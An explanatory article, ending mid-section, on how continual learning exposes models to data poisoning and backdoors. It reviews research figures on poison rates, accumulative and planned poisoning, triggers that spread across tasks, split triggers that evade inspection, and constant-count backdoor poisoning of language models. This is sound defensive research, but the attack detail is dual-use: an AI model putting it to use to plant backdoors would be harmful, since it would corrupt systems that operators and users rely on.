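# Security risks of continual learning: why sequential updates give attackers new ways to plant backdoors

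## What are continual learning and backdoor attacks?

Continual learning, also called incremental or lifelong learning, means training a single machine-learning model on a sequence of datasets that arrive over time, usually without full access to the earlier ones. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The two fields developed separately. Work on continual learning dates to the late 1980s, when psychologists noticed how poorly neural networks retained old abilities, while *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave one of the earliest accounts of backdoors in such networks. Because a model that keeps training also keeps taking in data, sequential training may expose it to more tampering than a single round would.

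Take a company that makes digital maps. It runs a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a list of categories, to identify road signs in photographs, and four suppliers send it labelled photographs every month. One-shot training would mean gathering a fixed collection of photographs, training once and leaving the model as it is. A continual learner instead starts from the model as it stood at the end of April, trains it on May's photographs, puts the result into service and does the same again in June. Each month is a task, meaning one stage of the sequence with its own batch of training data. (The literature uses "task" in several senses, which is why van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, write "context" instead.)

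The datasets for successive tasks are usually written D_1, D_2, …, D_T, and training at step t uses D_t. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) states the strict condition that none of the earlier datasets, D_1 to D_{t−1}, is available during step t. Many methods relax this condition and keep a small store of old examples.

Continual learning is attractive because training a large network takes a great deal of computation, and updating it should take less than starting over. In practice, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies tend to retrain from scratch periodically on all their data, because training on the new data alone fails and even continued training on old and new data together often gives disappointing results. A company that does this is not using continual learning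 in the strict sense, although it still takes in new photographs from its suppliers every month.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. If the loss is computed only on June's photographs, training adjusts the weights to fit those photographs, including weights the network relied on to recognize January's signs. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 trained simple networks on one set of data after another and found that performance on the earlier data dropped drastically after only a little training on the new set. These results contradicted a 1986 guess by Hinton and colleagues that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. The same network can learn both sets if the training interleaves them,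 so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

Split MNIST, a standard test of forgetting, divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) trained a network on all ten digits together, and it recognised 98.17% of the test images. When they trained the same kind of network on the five tasks in turn, with no protection against forgetting, it scored 19.89%, about what it would get by recognising only the last two digits. Language models can also forget what they learned earlier. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified theoretical model of training and derives that further training without protection completely replaces the facts from pretraining, while the model learns the new facts faster than one trained from scratch would. The paper also reports this combination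 of fast learning and catastrophic forgetting in its experiments.

Freezing a network's weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. Researchers call this tension the stability-plasticity dilemma. Stability is the retention of old abilities, plasticity is the capacity to acquire new ones, and increasing one usually reduces the other. Average accuracy can hide this tradeoff, because a network that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as one that scores 100% and then 0%. Careful studies therefore report each task separately.

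### Three families of anti-forgetting methods

Most techniques against forgetting belong to one of three families, which *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) lists as replay, regularisation (penalties) and architecture. Replay, the most common, mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one. These examples may come from a buffer of stored data or from a generator, a second model that learns to imitate the earlier data. With a buffer, the map company might keep a hundred old photographs of each sign and add the loss on these to the loss on June's batch. A generator removes the need to store photographs, but a good one is hard to train when the images are complex. On Split CIFAR-100, a harder test with small colour photographs in a hundred classes, a network that had to choose among all the classes reached 37.57% accuracy with stored examples and 9.67% with a standard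 generator.

Another family of methods gives each task separate parts of the network. This can mean a separate output layer for each month, a different subset of active neurons, or new components trained while the old ones stay frozen. At the extreme, each task has its own network, which prevents forgetting but also prevents what is learned in one month from helping in another. The system also needs a way to select which part to use for a given photograph.

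Penalties leave the whole network in use and make certain changes expensive. The best-known example is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at the AI company DeepMind. Training on a new task minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ stands for all the weights in the network and θ_i for one of them. L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task's data. θ*_i is the value of weight i when training on the earlier task ended, so the squared bracket measures how far the weight has moved since then. F_i estimates how much the earlier task depends on that weight. The sum runs over every weight. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much keeping old abilities counts relative to learning new ones. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Kirkpatrick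 and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with a stiffness that differs from weight to weight.

Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.5. If F_i is 8 for the first weight and 0.08 for the second, the first move adds 1 to the loss and the second adds 0.01. The network will therefore learn the new task mainly by changing weights like the second. Large networks usually have many settings of the weights that solve a task about equally well, so a solution to the new task is likely to exist close to the old one.

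F_i comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. The calculation runs the old inputs through the trained network and measures how strongly the log-probability of each possible label responds to a small change in θ_i. It squares that response, averages over the labels, weighting each by the probability the network assigns it, and then averages over the inputs. The full Fisher information has an entry for every pair of weights. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal entries, one per weight, so it ignores how weights act together.

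The formula also has a justification in probability theory. For an old dataset D_A and a new dataset D_B, independent of each other, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on θ. The middle term therefore contains everything the network learned from the old data, so the old data are no longer needed. That term is too complicated to compute exactly, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate the distribution in it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, where F_i sets how narrow the curve is in each direction. Taking the logarithm of this curve gives a quadratic penalty like the one above.

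They also tried one equal penalty on all weights. This reduced forgetting, but the network could not learn the new task properly because the penalty also restricted weights that the old task hardly used. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that elastic weight consolidation reduces forgetting considerably and slightly slows the learning of new tasks. Accuracy also depends on how F_i is calculated. In van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), an exact calculation gave 84.91% accuracy on a test with ten classes of colour photographs. A shortcut common in software libraries gave 83.38%, and training without any penalty gave 69.53%.

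The borders between the families are not fixed. Some penalties, such as the one used in "learning without forgetting", act on the network's outputs and let the weights change as long as the outputs stay similar. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) classify context-dependent gating, which switches on a different set of neurons for each task, as a penalty method, while most other authors group it with the methods that have separate parts. Whether one family is described as safer than another can therefore depend on who classified the methods.

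### What the model is told at test time

The difficulty of continual learning also depends on what information the model receives when it is used. In task-incremental learning, it receives the identity of the task along with the input. If the map company added one country a month and each photograph came with a location, the model would only have to choose among that country's signs. In domain-incremental learning, the model does not receive the task's identity and does not need it, because the categories stay the same and only the conditions change, as when January's photographs show snow and July's do not. In class-incremental learning, each task adds new categories, and the model must choose among all the categories it has been trained on without receiving the task's identity. Formally, with inputs X, tasks C and labels within a task Y, the model has to learn a mapping from X × C to Y,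 from X to Y, or from X to C × Y, respectively.

A monthly stream of road signs is mostly domain-incremental, but becomes partly class-incremental whenever a new kind of sign appears. The figures below are test accuracies on Split MNIST, in percent, from the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues.

| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
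| In sequence, no protection | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
| Replay, 100 stored examples per class | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
| Separate network for each task | 99.57 | n/a | n/a |
| All data together | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |

Elastic weight consolidation almost closes the gap when the model is given the task label, but it does next to nothing in the class-incremental case. This is probably because a penalty can preserve the distinction between 0 and 1 while the network learns to tell 2 from 3, but the network never has to tell 1 from 2 during training. Replay mixes old digits with new ones, so the network can learn that distinction too. The difference between the two settings also affects security experiments. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) leaves penalty methods out of its class-incremental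 tests because they perform so poorly there. Findings about penalty methods in the task-incremental setting are weak evidence about models that must work without task labels.

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. One aim is to make the model worse. A supplier who mislabels signs at random, for example, degrades the map company's classifier for everybody. Ordinary performance measures usually reveal this kind of poisoning, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In continual learning, attackers may also target a particular task. Some attacks try to bring back the forgetting of old tasks, and Kluss and Bunzel study poison that hinders the learning of later tasks.

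Gu and colleagues set two conditions for a backdoor. The model's accuracy on the user's own validation data must stay high enough for the user to accept it, and its output on inputs that carry the trigger must differ from that of an honestly trained model. Their backdoored street-sign classifier labeled a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on unmarked signs. A targeted backdoor leads to an output the attacker has picked, such as "speed limit", while an untargeted one leads to any wrong answer.

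Evasion happens entirely after training. The attacker changes the input, for instance by adding a faint pattern to the image, and exploits a weakness already present in a model trained without tampering. A backdoor attacker has to act twice, first to get the trigger into training and later to present it to the finished model. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

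Guo and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks that lower a model's overall performance, whereas NIST treats backdoors as one kind of poisoning. NIST's usage is more convenient for continual learning because most of the experiments alter training data, and a backdoor is one possible result.

### Measuring an attack

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, so it depends on which examples are counted. If the map company receives 2,000 photographs in May, and a supplier who sent 500 of them has altered 20, the poison rate is 4% for that supplier's delivery and 1% for May's batch. After ten months with batches of equal size, it is 0.1% for everything the model has seen. Zhong and colleagues use rates between 0.1% and 5% of the poisoned task's training set. In a sequence of ten equal tasks, 5% of one task is 0.5% of the whole.

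The company tests the updated model on 1,000 untouched photographs, and it labels 950 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 95%. If a model trained without the poison labels 955 correctly, the attack has lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point, which few people would notice. The second test uses 400 photographs that carry the trigger but don't show the sign the attacker wants the model to report. The model reports that sign for 360 of them, so the attack success rate is 90%. Photographs that really show the attacker's sign are excluded because reporting it would be correct. A model trained without the poison would also report that sign now and then, say for 4 of the 400, so the 90% should be compared with 1% rather than zero.

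For an untargeted backdoor, every wrong answer counts as a success, so the attack's success rate is compared with the clean model's total error rate on triggered photographs. Some studies, including one by Zhong and colleagues, instead report accuracy on triggered inputs, where a low number means a strong attack. In continual learning, the result also depends on when the model is tested. The 90% figure describes the model at the end of May. Only new tests after June and July can show whether the backdoor is persistent, meaning that it survives later training on clean data.

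### What the attacker can reach

Every experiment assumes a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The evidence on continual learning covers four levels of attacker access.

The most limited attacker controls some or all of the data for one task. In the example, this is a supplier who tampers with a single month's delivery. Zhong and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the current task's training set, can poison at most 5% of it, and cannot change the code or the training process. If the map company labels the photographs itself, the supplier can alter images but cannot give them false labels. Researchers call attacks under this restriction clean-label attacks.

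An attacker who can alter the data for several tasks can spread the poison across them. A supplier might alter a few photographs every month, or several suppliers might act together. Zhong and colleagues consider institutions that take turns training one shared model, with poison in the data of several of them. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) classifies attacks that lower accuracy by how often they occur and how much the attacker may change each time. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and infrequent if that number stays below a fixed limit however long the sequence becomes.

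An attacker with access to the training code or process does not need to supply any data. Guo and colleagues describe one attacker who alters the code that computes the loss, so that the company poisons its own model when it runs a software library it trusts. They describe another who controls all the training for a single task, while the other tasks are trained honestly. An outside firm that trains the model for the company has even more power. The outsourced trainer in *BadNets* can add data, change the settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the model passes the user's accuracy check.

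The fourth level is the model before release. Most companies download a network that somebody else has trained and adapt it, rather than training one from scratch. If that network already contains a backdoor, the monthly updates begin from a compromised model, and the attacker needs no contact with the map company or its suppliers. However, the attacker can't control the later training, all of which the backdoor has to survive.

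An attacker's knowledge can vary independently of their access. Hu and Duan assume an adversary who knows the model's current state and the dataset, a pessimistic assumption that suits a study of what a defence can guarantee. Zhong and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals. Success by such an attacker is stronger evidence of practical danger than an equally high success rate for someone who can rewrite the training code.

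## Does learning in a sequence give an attacker more chances?

Zhong and colleagues argue that it does, and they support the claim with a calculation. Suppose a model learns n tasks one after another, and an attacker succeeds in poisoning each task with probability p, independently of the others. Any one task stays clean with probability 1 − p. Since the tasks are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all n tasks stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker therefore poisons at least one task with probability

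1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of poisoned tasks is np. Both quantities grow with the length of the sequence.

If each of ten tasks has a 30% chance of being poisoned (p = 0.3, n = 10), Zhong and colleagues put the probability that at least one is poisoned at 97.17%, compared with 30% "in conventional learning scenarios". They chose p = 0.3 as an example and did not estimate it from real incidents, and the result depends heavily on it. If p is 0.01, the risk is 9.6% over ten tasks and does not pass one half until the 69th. They also test a case with three poisoned tasks, the average number in their example, and find that altering 1% of the data in each did about as much damage as altering 5% in a single task.

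### What the formula counts

The 30% risk comes from one data source and the 97% risk from ten. A fair comparison would train the one-shot model on the same ten sources, pooled into a single dataset. Each source still has a 0.3 probability of being poisoned, so the pool is free of poison with probability 0.7^10, and the risk is again 97.17%. The difference comes entirely from the number of independent sources, not from training on them in sequence.

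A weaker claim is true: updating a model gives an attacker more chances, because a model that takes in new data for years receives more deliveries than one trained once. But this applies equally to a company that retrains from scratch every month on a growing collection. That company also trains on a poisoned delivery again each month until somebody removes it.

The assumption of independence matters too. If one supplier provides all ten tasks and is dishonest with probability 0.3, the risk stays at 30% however long the sequence runs. The expected number of poisoned tasks is still three, but the actual number is either none or ten. If each of the map company's four suppliers is either always honest or always dishonest, the risk that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, after one month and after ten.

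The formula also leaves out inspection. Suppose the company checks every delivery and has an independent 90% chance of catching each poisoned one. The probability that poison gets through each month falls from 0.3 to 0.03, and the risk over ten months falls from 97% to about 26%. A real check may do worse. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that caught 80% of poisoned tasks for one kind of attack and 60% for another. Those rates would leave ten-month risks of 46% and 72%. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, since an attacker who finds a kind of poison that gets past the check can send it every month.

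Finally, the calculation gives the chance that tampered data enter training at some point, but not the chance that they produce a backdoor that still works when the company deploys the model.

### Concentrated poison

A single supplier can control a larger share of the training data at a given moment when a model learns tasks in sequence than when it trains on all of them pooled together. Suppose there are ten tasks of 6,000 examples each, and an attacker alters 60 examples in one of them. The poisoned examples make up 1% of the data while the continual learner trains on that task, but only 0.1% of the 60,000 examples used in one-shot training. If a task is small enough, a supplier could poison most of its data, which is rarely possible in a large pool.

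Pawlak and colleagues tested this extreme case. Their attacker has the data of one task, knows nothing about the model or the other tasks, and applies ordinary image corruptions such as blur to lower accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. In the more damaging variant, the attacker corrupts only half of the task's classes, so the network learns to tell the classes apart by the corruption instead of by what the pictures show.

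The experiment used CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, divided into five tasks, with the poison in the third. When the network trained on all the classes together, the corrupted images did not harm the other classes. Final accuracy on the classes of the first two tasks was 93.4% without poison and 93.8% with it. When the network learned the tasks in sequence, using the penalty method "learning without forgetting", the same corruption reduced final accuracy on the two earlier tasks from 62.3% to 43.8%, and on the two later ones from 63.9% to 50.2%. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference to isolation, because in the sequence the network trains on the corrupted task without the clean classes that counterbalance it in joint training.

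The damage was less consistent when the network was trained with elastic weight consolidation. Under the same attack, accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 11.6% to 3.7%, while accuracy on later tasks rose slightly. That network scored only 18.2% overall without poison, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

This evidence supports the concern about small tasks that one supplier controls almost completely, but not the concern about 60 bad examples in 6,000. On CIFAR-100, the attack worked well when it corrupted every image in half of the task's classes, and much less well when it corrupted 80% of those images. Storing clean examples of earlier tasks also weakened the attack, because training then resembles training on all tasks together.

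The share of training data that is poisoned may hardly matter for backdoors in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with the same number of poisoned documents in each training set. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. 100 documents were not enough. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with a smaller dataset, showed the same pattern. If this holds more widely, 60 poisoned examples are about as dangerous in a pool of 60,000 as in a task of 6,000.

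Souly and colleagues also varied the share of each training batch that was poisoned. When the share was larger, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest this is because the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, and putting more of the examples in each batch leaves fewer such steps. An attacker who concentrates the examples too heavily could therefore waste some of them.

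The two sets of results are compatible because the attacks differ. Every clean example that teaches the right answer counteracts an attack on general accuracy, but clean examples do almost nothing to counteract a rare trigger because they hardly ever contain it. This would explain why dilution protects well against corrupted images and poorly against backdoors, although neither study tested the explanation directly.

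### Attackers who plan over many updates

In one-shot training, the attacker has to choose all the poison before training begins. With repeated updates, the attacker can watch how the model behaves as it learns and choose the next poison in response. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calls this dynamic poisoning. For instance, a dishonest supplier of road-sign photographs could test each month's released classifier before preparing the next delivery.

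Hu and Duan describe persistent manipulation over many tasks as a vulnerability unique to continual learning. "Unique" is probably too strong, because the supplier could also get feedback by studying the monthly releases of a company that retrains from scratch. Continual learning differs in that the model's weights carry over from one update to the next, so an attacker can move them a little at a time.

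Most of the research on this question uses data streams, in which the model updates after every example or small batch. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, showed that an example's position in the stream matters. They trained simple linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples and let an attacker alter a limited number of them. The attacker knew every example and its position in advance. Attacks that took the order into account reduced accuracy more than attacks designed for a fixed dataset, except on a synthetic dataset with only two dimensions.

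The best positions to attack depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, and on which models the attacker wanted to damage. If the attacker cared only about the final model and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the attacks concentrated on the end of the stream. If the rate fell quickly, they concentrated on the beginning, where each example had the most influence. An attacker who wanted to damage the model throughout its use also usually did better by starting early.

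Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows future data. Their attacker sees the current model and the data so far, knows the learning rule, and can alter each example as it arrives. Each step adds a penalty for how far the model is from the attacker's goal and another for how much the attacker changed the example, and the attacker tries to keep the total low over the whole stream. This makes poisoning a control problem, like steering a vehicle while using as little fuel as possible.

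In a test with artificial data, the learner had to find the centres of two clusters, and the attacker tried to push its estimates in the opposite direction while minimising a total penalty. Over 500 steps, the penalty was 3,643 if the attacker did nothing. A greedy attacker, who minimised the penalty one step at a time, reduced it only to 3,372. An attacker who planned ahead and revised the plan at every step reached 1,265, and an imaginary attacker who knew all the future data reached 1,256. The attacker who planned ahead accepted high penalties early on to move the model quickly, and then needed only small changes to hold it in place. The pattern was similar on ten real datasets, although attackers who could plan only a short way ahead gained less.

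These results are stronger evidence that planning ahead helps an attacker than that seeing the current model does. The greedy attacker also saw the current model at every step and achieved almost nothing, while Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker fixed every change in advance. Neither study compares a planner who sees the model with an equally capable planner who doesn't, so neither shows how much a supplier gains from testing each release. Both studies also used small models. Zhang and colleagues list planting a backdoor among the possible uses of their method, but their experiments steer the whole model towards a chosen target.

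Simpler attacks on data streams may be easier to withstand. *Online AutoML* (2026) tests classifiers for networks of connected devices against flipped labels and added noise, which an attacker can introduce without seeing the model. With adversarial training as a defence, the best of five learners still had F1-scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.904 against flipped labels and 0.933 against noise at the highest poisoning rate tested.

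### Poison that accumulates

A company that monitors accuracy may notice a model getting steadily worse and stop the updates. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to avoid detection in this way. The attack first prepares the model over many updates while accuracy stays close to normal, then uses one further batch to make accuracy collapse before anybody can intervene. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives this attack as its example for real-time streams.

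The principle follows from what a single training step does. Let θ be the current weights, S the next batch, V a set of clean validation data and β the learning rate. After a step on S, the loss on V is approximately

L(V; θ) − β ∇L(V; θ) · ∇L(S; θ)

Each ∇L is a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights increases that loss fastest. In normal training the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so their product is positive and learning from S lowers the loss on V. An attacker wants the product to be strongly negative. Ordinary poisoning changes only S, while the accumulating attack also changes θ through the earlier updates, until training on even an unmodified batch can raise the loss on V. Throughout this preparation, the attacker has to keep the loss on V within a small margin of its original value.

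Pang and colleagues call the last batch a "trigger batch", but it acts during training and damages the model for all inputs, unlike a backdoor's trigger.

They tested two settings on CIFAR-10, each starting from a network already trained for 40 passes over clean data. In the first, the attacker could make only small changes to the images. The second simulated federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending changes to its weights instead of their data. In this setting the attacker altered the weight changes directly, which gives much more power than supplying images does. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the image version and tested a defence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

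| Experiment | What the attacker alters | Before the last batch | After the last batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, no preparation | Images | 83.38 | 80.52 |
| Pang and colleagues, with preparation | Images | 81.16 | 70.13 |
| Pang and colleagues, no preparation | Weight changes | 83.38 | 72.07 |
| Pang and colleagues, with preparation | Weight changes | 82.09 | 27.66 |
| Zhu and colleagues, with preparation | Images | 75.7 | 50.4 |
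| Zhu and colleagues, with preparation and defence | Images | 81.2 | 77.3 |

The most striking drop, from 82.09% to 27.66% in a single step, occurred in the federated setting after 1,000 steps of preparation. The last batch in that run was clean. For an attacker limited to images, preparation increased the one-step drop from about 3 points to 11. The drop reached 12 points when Pang and colleagues also changed a setting of the training algorithm, which someone who only supplies data could not do.

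The 1,000 steps amount to two passes over the data, so even an attacker who altered every example in them would have poisoned only 4.76% of all the examples the network had processed. When the attacker could alter only 10% of each batch of images, the model still lost 6 points in the last step.

In Zhu and colleagues' replication, the preparation was much easier to notice. Accuracy dropped from 86.3% to 75.7% before the last batch, and a single poisoned batch was enough to push the training loss to the monitor's limit. A company watching its accuracy would have had a warning, but very little time to act.

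The attack also assumes that the attacker sees the model's weights at every step, and the published method assumes that the last batch is known from the start. The map company's supplier would see a released model only once a month and would not control the order of the photographs within a month's training. Retraining from scratch would remove the prepared weights, although any poisoned photographs would remain in the collection. The experiments show that small changes can add up in a model that is never retrained from scratch, but they are weak evidence about monthly updates.

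### When the earlier data are gone

If somebody discovers in August that May's photographs contained poison, a company that kept all its training data can delete them and retrain on the rest, though this takes computation. A company that discarded each batch after training a continual learner on it can't inspect May's photographs or retrain without them.

Losing the old data also makes the poison harder to notice. Pawlak and colleagues point out that a company without the old photographs can check the updated model only on the new task. Its validation images usually come from the same delivery as the training images, so a corrupt delivery corrupts the test too. In their experiments, poisoned models reached reasonable accuracy on such validation data but did much worse on clean images. But losing the old data also limits the attacker. Hu and Duan assume that neither side can return to earlier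 datasets, so the attacker has to estimate the effect on old tasks from the current model.

The company can still keep old copies of the model, which take far less space than the data. Zhu and colleagues used such a copy to detect accumulating poison. Because the attacker adapts each poisoned image to the current weights, the current model and the older copy differ more in how they respond to poisoned images than to clean ones. When they simulated an attacker who knew about the comparison and tried to keep this difference small, the drop at the last batch shrank from 30 points to about 5.

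An old copy also lets the company undo a poisoned update. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each task and restoring them if the task turns out to be poisoned. If the company finds the poison at the end of May, it loses one month's update. If it finds the poison in August, it has to return to the April weights and repeat the training for June and July, which it can do only if it kept those months' photographs.

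## Can poison in one task affect tasks learned before or after it?

Suppose a supplier puts a trigger on some of the map company's May photographs and gives them a false label. After May's update, the trigger will probably work on signs like those in May's delivery. The backdoor would be far more useful to the supplier if the trigger also worked on kinds of signs that the classifier learned in January or will not learn until September. Cross-task spread is the effect of poison in one task on inputs from another. Forward spread affects later tasks, and backward spread affects earlier ones.

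The corrupted task in the experiment by Pawlak and colleagues harmed tasks on both sides of it, but it contained no backdoor.

### Eleven methods and ten tasks

Zhong and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, on 11 continual-learning methods. Four use penalties, including elastic weight consolidation and "learning without forgetting". Six use replay, three with a generator and three with stored examples. The last is context-dependent gating. Together, the experiments covered the task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental settings.

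Most of the experiments used permuted MNIST, a sequence of ten tasks built from the same handwritten digits. Each task uses a different shuffle of the pixels, applied identically to all its images. A shuffled digit looks like random specks to a person, but a network can learn to recognise it because the shuffle is consistent within the task.

In the main experiment, the attacker picked a random 5% of one task's 60,000 training images, stamped a simple fixed pattern (the trigger) on them, changed their labels to the first class of that task, and added them to the training set. Zhong and colleagues poisoned either the first task or the last, trained the model on all ten tasks, and tested it on images from every task, with and without the trigger. They ran each experiment three times.

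Accuracy on triggered images from the poisoned task fell to nearly zero for every method in the domain-incremental and class-incremental settings. The trigger also worked on tasks that contained no poison, though much better on those learned after the poisoned task than on those learned before it. With generative replay, poison in the first task drove accuracy on triggered images to nearly zero on all nine later tasks, while poison in the last task lowered it by only about 30% on the nine earlier ones.

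These figures count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. Every poisoned image in a task had the same false label, but Zhong and colleagues did not report how often the model gave that label to triggered images from other tasks. For the map company, their results would mean that a supplier can make the classifier misread signs from other months, but would not show that the supplier can make it report a stop sign from another month as a speed limit sign.

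### Why poison spreads forward more easily

Zhong and colleagues explain the asymmetry as a competition between what the network has learned about digits and what it has learned about the trigger. When an image contains the trigger, the stronger of the two determines the output.

If the first task contains the poison, the network learns the trigger quickly, because a fixed pattern is much easier to recognise than a handwritten digit. Neural networks tend to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label, which is called shortcut learning. The anti-forgetting method then preserves the response to the trigger along with everything else learned from the first task. Clean images in later tasks do little to counteract that response.

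If the poison comes in the tenth task, the network has already learned nine tasks from clean images, and the anti-forgetting method preserves what it learned. A triggered image from the third task therefore activates both a well-established response to the digit and a new response to the trigger, and the response to the digit often determines the output. Zhong and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it, for example by measuring which part of an image determined the output.

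Generative replay can also spread poison to later tasks more directly, because the generator can copy the trigger along with the rest of the earlier data. In a separate test on Split MNIST, Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task (digits 0 and 1) and examined the images the generator produced while the network learned the third task. The trigger appeared on generated 0s and 1s, and also on generated 2s and 3s, even though the training data for the second task (digits 2 and 3) was clean.

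Those copies may also have false labels. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) describes a form of generative replay in which the previous version of the model labels the generated images. If that version already responds to the trigger, it may assign the attacker's label to a generated 2 that contains the trigger. The next round of training will then include a poisoned example that no supplier sent.

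The loss function in generative replay may add to the asymmetry. While the network learns task number T, it minimises

L = (1/T) L_new + (1 − 1/T) L_replay

where L_new is the loss on the current task's data and L_replay is the loss on generated examples of the earlier tasks. During the first task there is nothing to replay, so poison that makes up 5% of the data has about 5% of the weight in training. During the tenth task the new data have a weight of one tenth, and the same amount of poison has about 0.5%. This can't be the whole explanation, since 0.5% was enough for the trigger to work on the tenth task itself.

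An attacker may also be able to avoid relying on backward spread, the weaker direction. When several institutions take turns training a shared model, the model can go around the group more than once. Zhong and colleagues point out that every institution then trains the model after the attacker at some point, so forward spread would be enough to reach all of them, but they did not test this.

### Separate sub-networks

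Poison in one task can affect other tasks even when the model receives the identity of the task and could therefore treat each task separately. Zhong and colleagues tested five methods in this task-incremental setting, and in four of them the trigger still affected other tasks. These four had a separate output layer for each task but shared the rest of the network, and shared layers that respond to a trigger can affect every output layer.

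Context-dependent gating was the exception. It assigns each task a random subset of neurons, and the subsets overlap only partly, so most of the neurons that learn the trigger in one task are inactive in the next. The method works only when the model receives the task's identity.

The protection may also depend on how much the attacker controls. Zhong and colleagues' attacker only supplied data. Guo and colleagues' attacker controlled all the training for one task and achieved average success rates between 82% and 94% against the same method, depending on the network and dataset. Separation also does not protect the poisoned task itself. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* points out that a new component can learn the trigger directly from the task it was added for.

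### Less poison and more poisoned tasks

Zhong and colleagues repeated the domain-incremental and class-incremental experiments with less poison, at rates of 2.5%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.1% of the poisoned task's training set. Most methods remained highly vulnerable at rates above 1%, and even at 0.1%, every method's accuracy on triggered inputs fell noticeably.

The most striking result came from elastic weight consolidation in the domain-incremental setting. With 0.1% of the first task poisoned, average accuracy on triggered images from all ten tasks was 14.48%, about 80 percentage points lower than without the attack. That is 60 of the first task's 60,000 images, or 0.01% of the images in the whole sequence. The accuracy is also close to the lowest this attack could produce, because if the test included real 0s, a network that answered "0" to every triggered image would still be right about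 a tenth of the time.

Zhong and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data in each of tasks 2, 5 and 8 and tested four methods in the domain-incremental setting. This did at least as much damage as the single-task attack, which poisoned 5% of one task's data, even though the attacker altered only 1,800 images instead of 3,000.

This comparison makes it hard to judge how much an attacker gains by splitting the poison across three tasks. In the three-task attack, only task 1 came before all of the poison, so forward spread could reach nearly every task. In the single-task attack on task 10, only the weaker backward spread could reach the other tasks. A single attack on task 1 at about 1% also seriously damaged most methods. Zhong and colleagues did not test the same 1,800 images in the first or second task alone, which would have isolated the benefit of using three tasks.

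Spreading the poison has a clearer advantage in concealment. In another version of the experiment, the attack also worked when each poisoned task contained only a fragment of the trigger and the attacker used the complete pattern at test time. Someone inspecting a single month's delivery would see only a fragment and might not connect it with the others.

### False memories of earlier tasks

The first experiments on backward spread appeared three years earlier, in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020). The attack is based on an idea from psychology, that misleading information after an event can distort a person's memory of it. The attacker wants the model to misclassify images from the first task, but alters only the data of later tasks.

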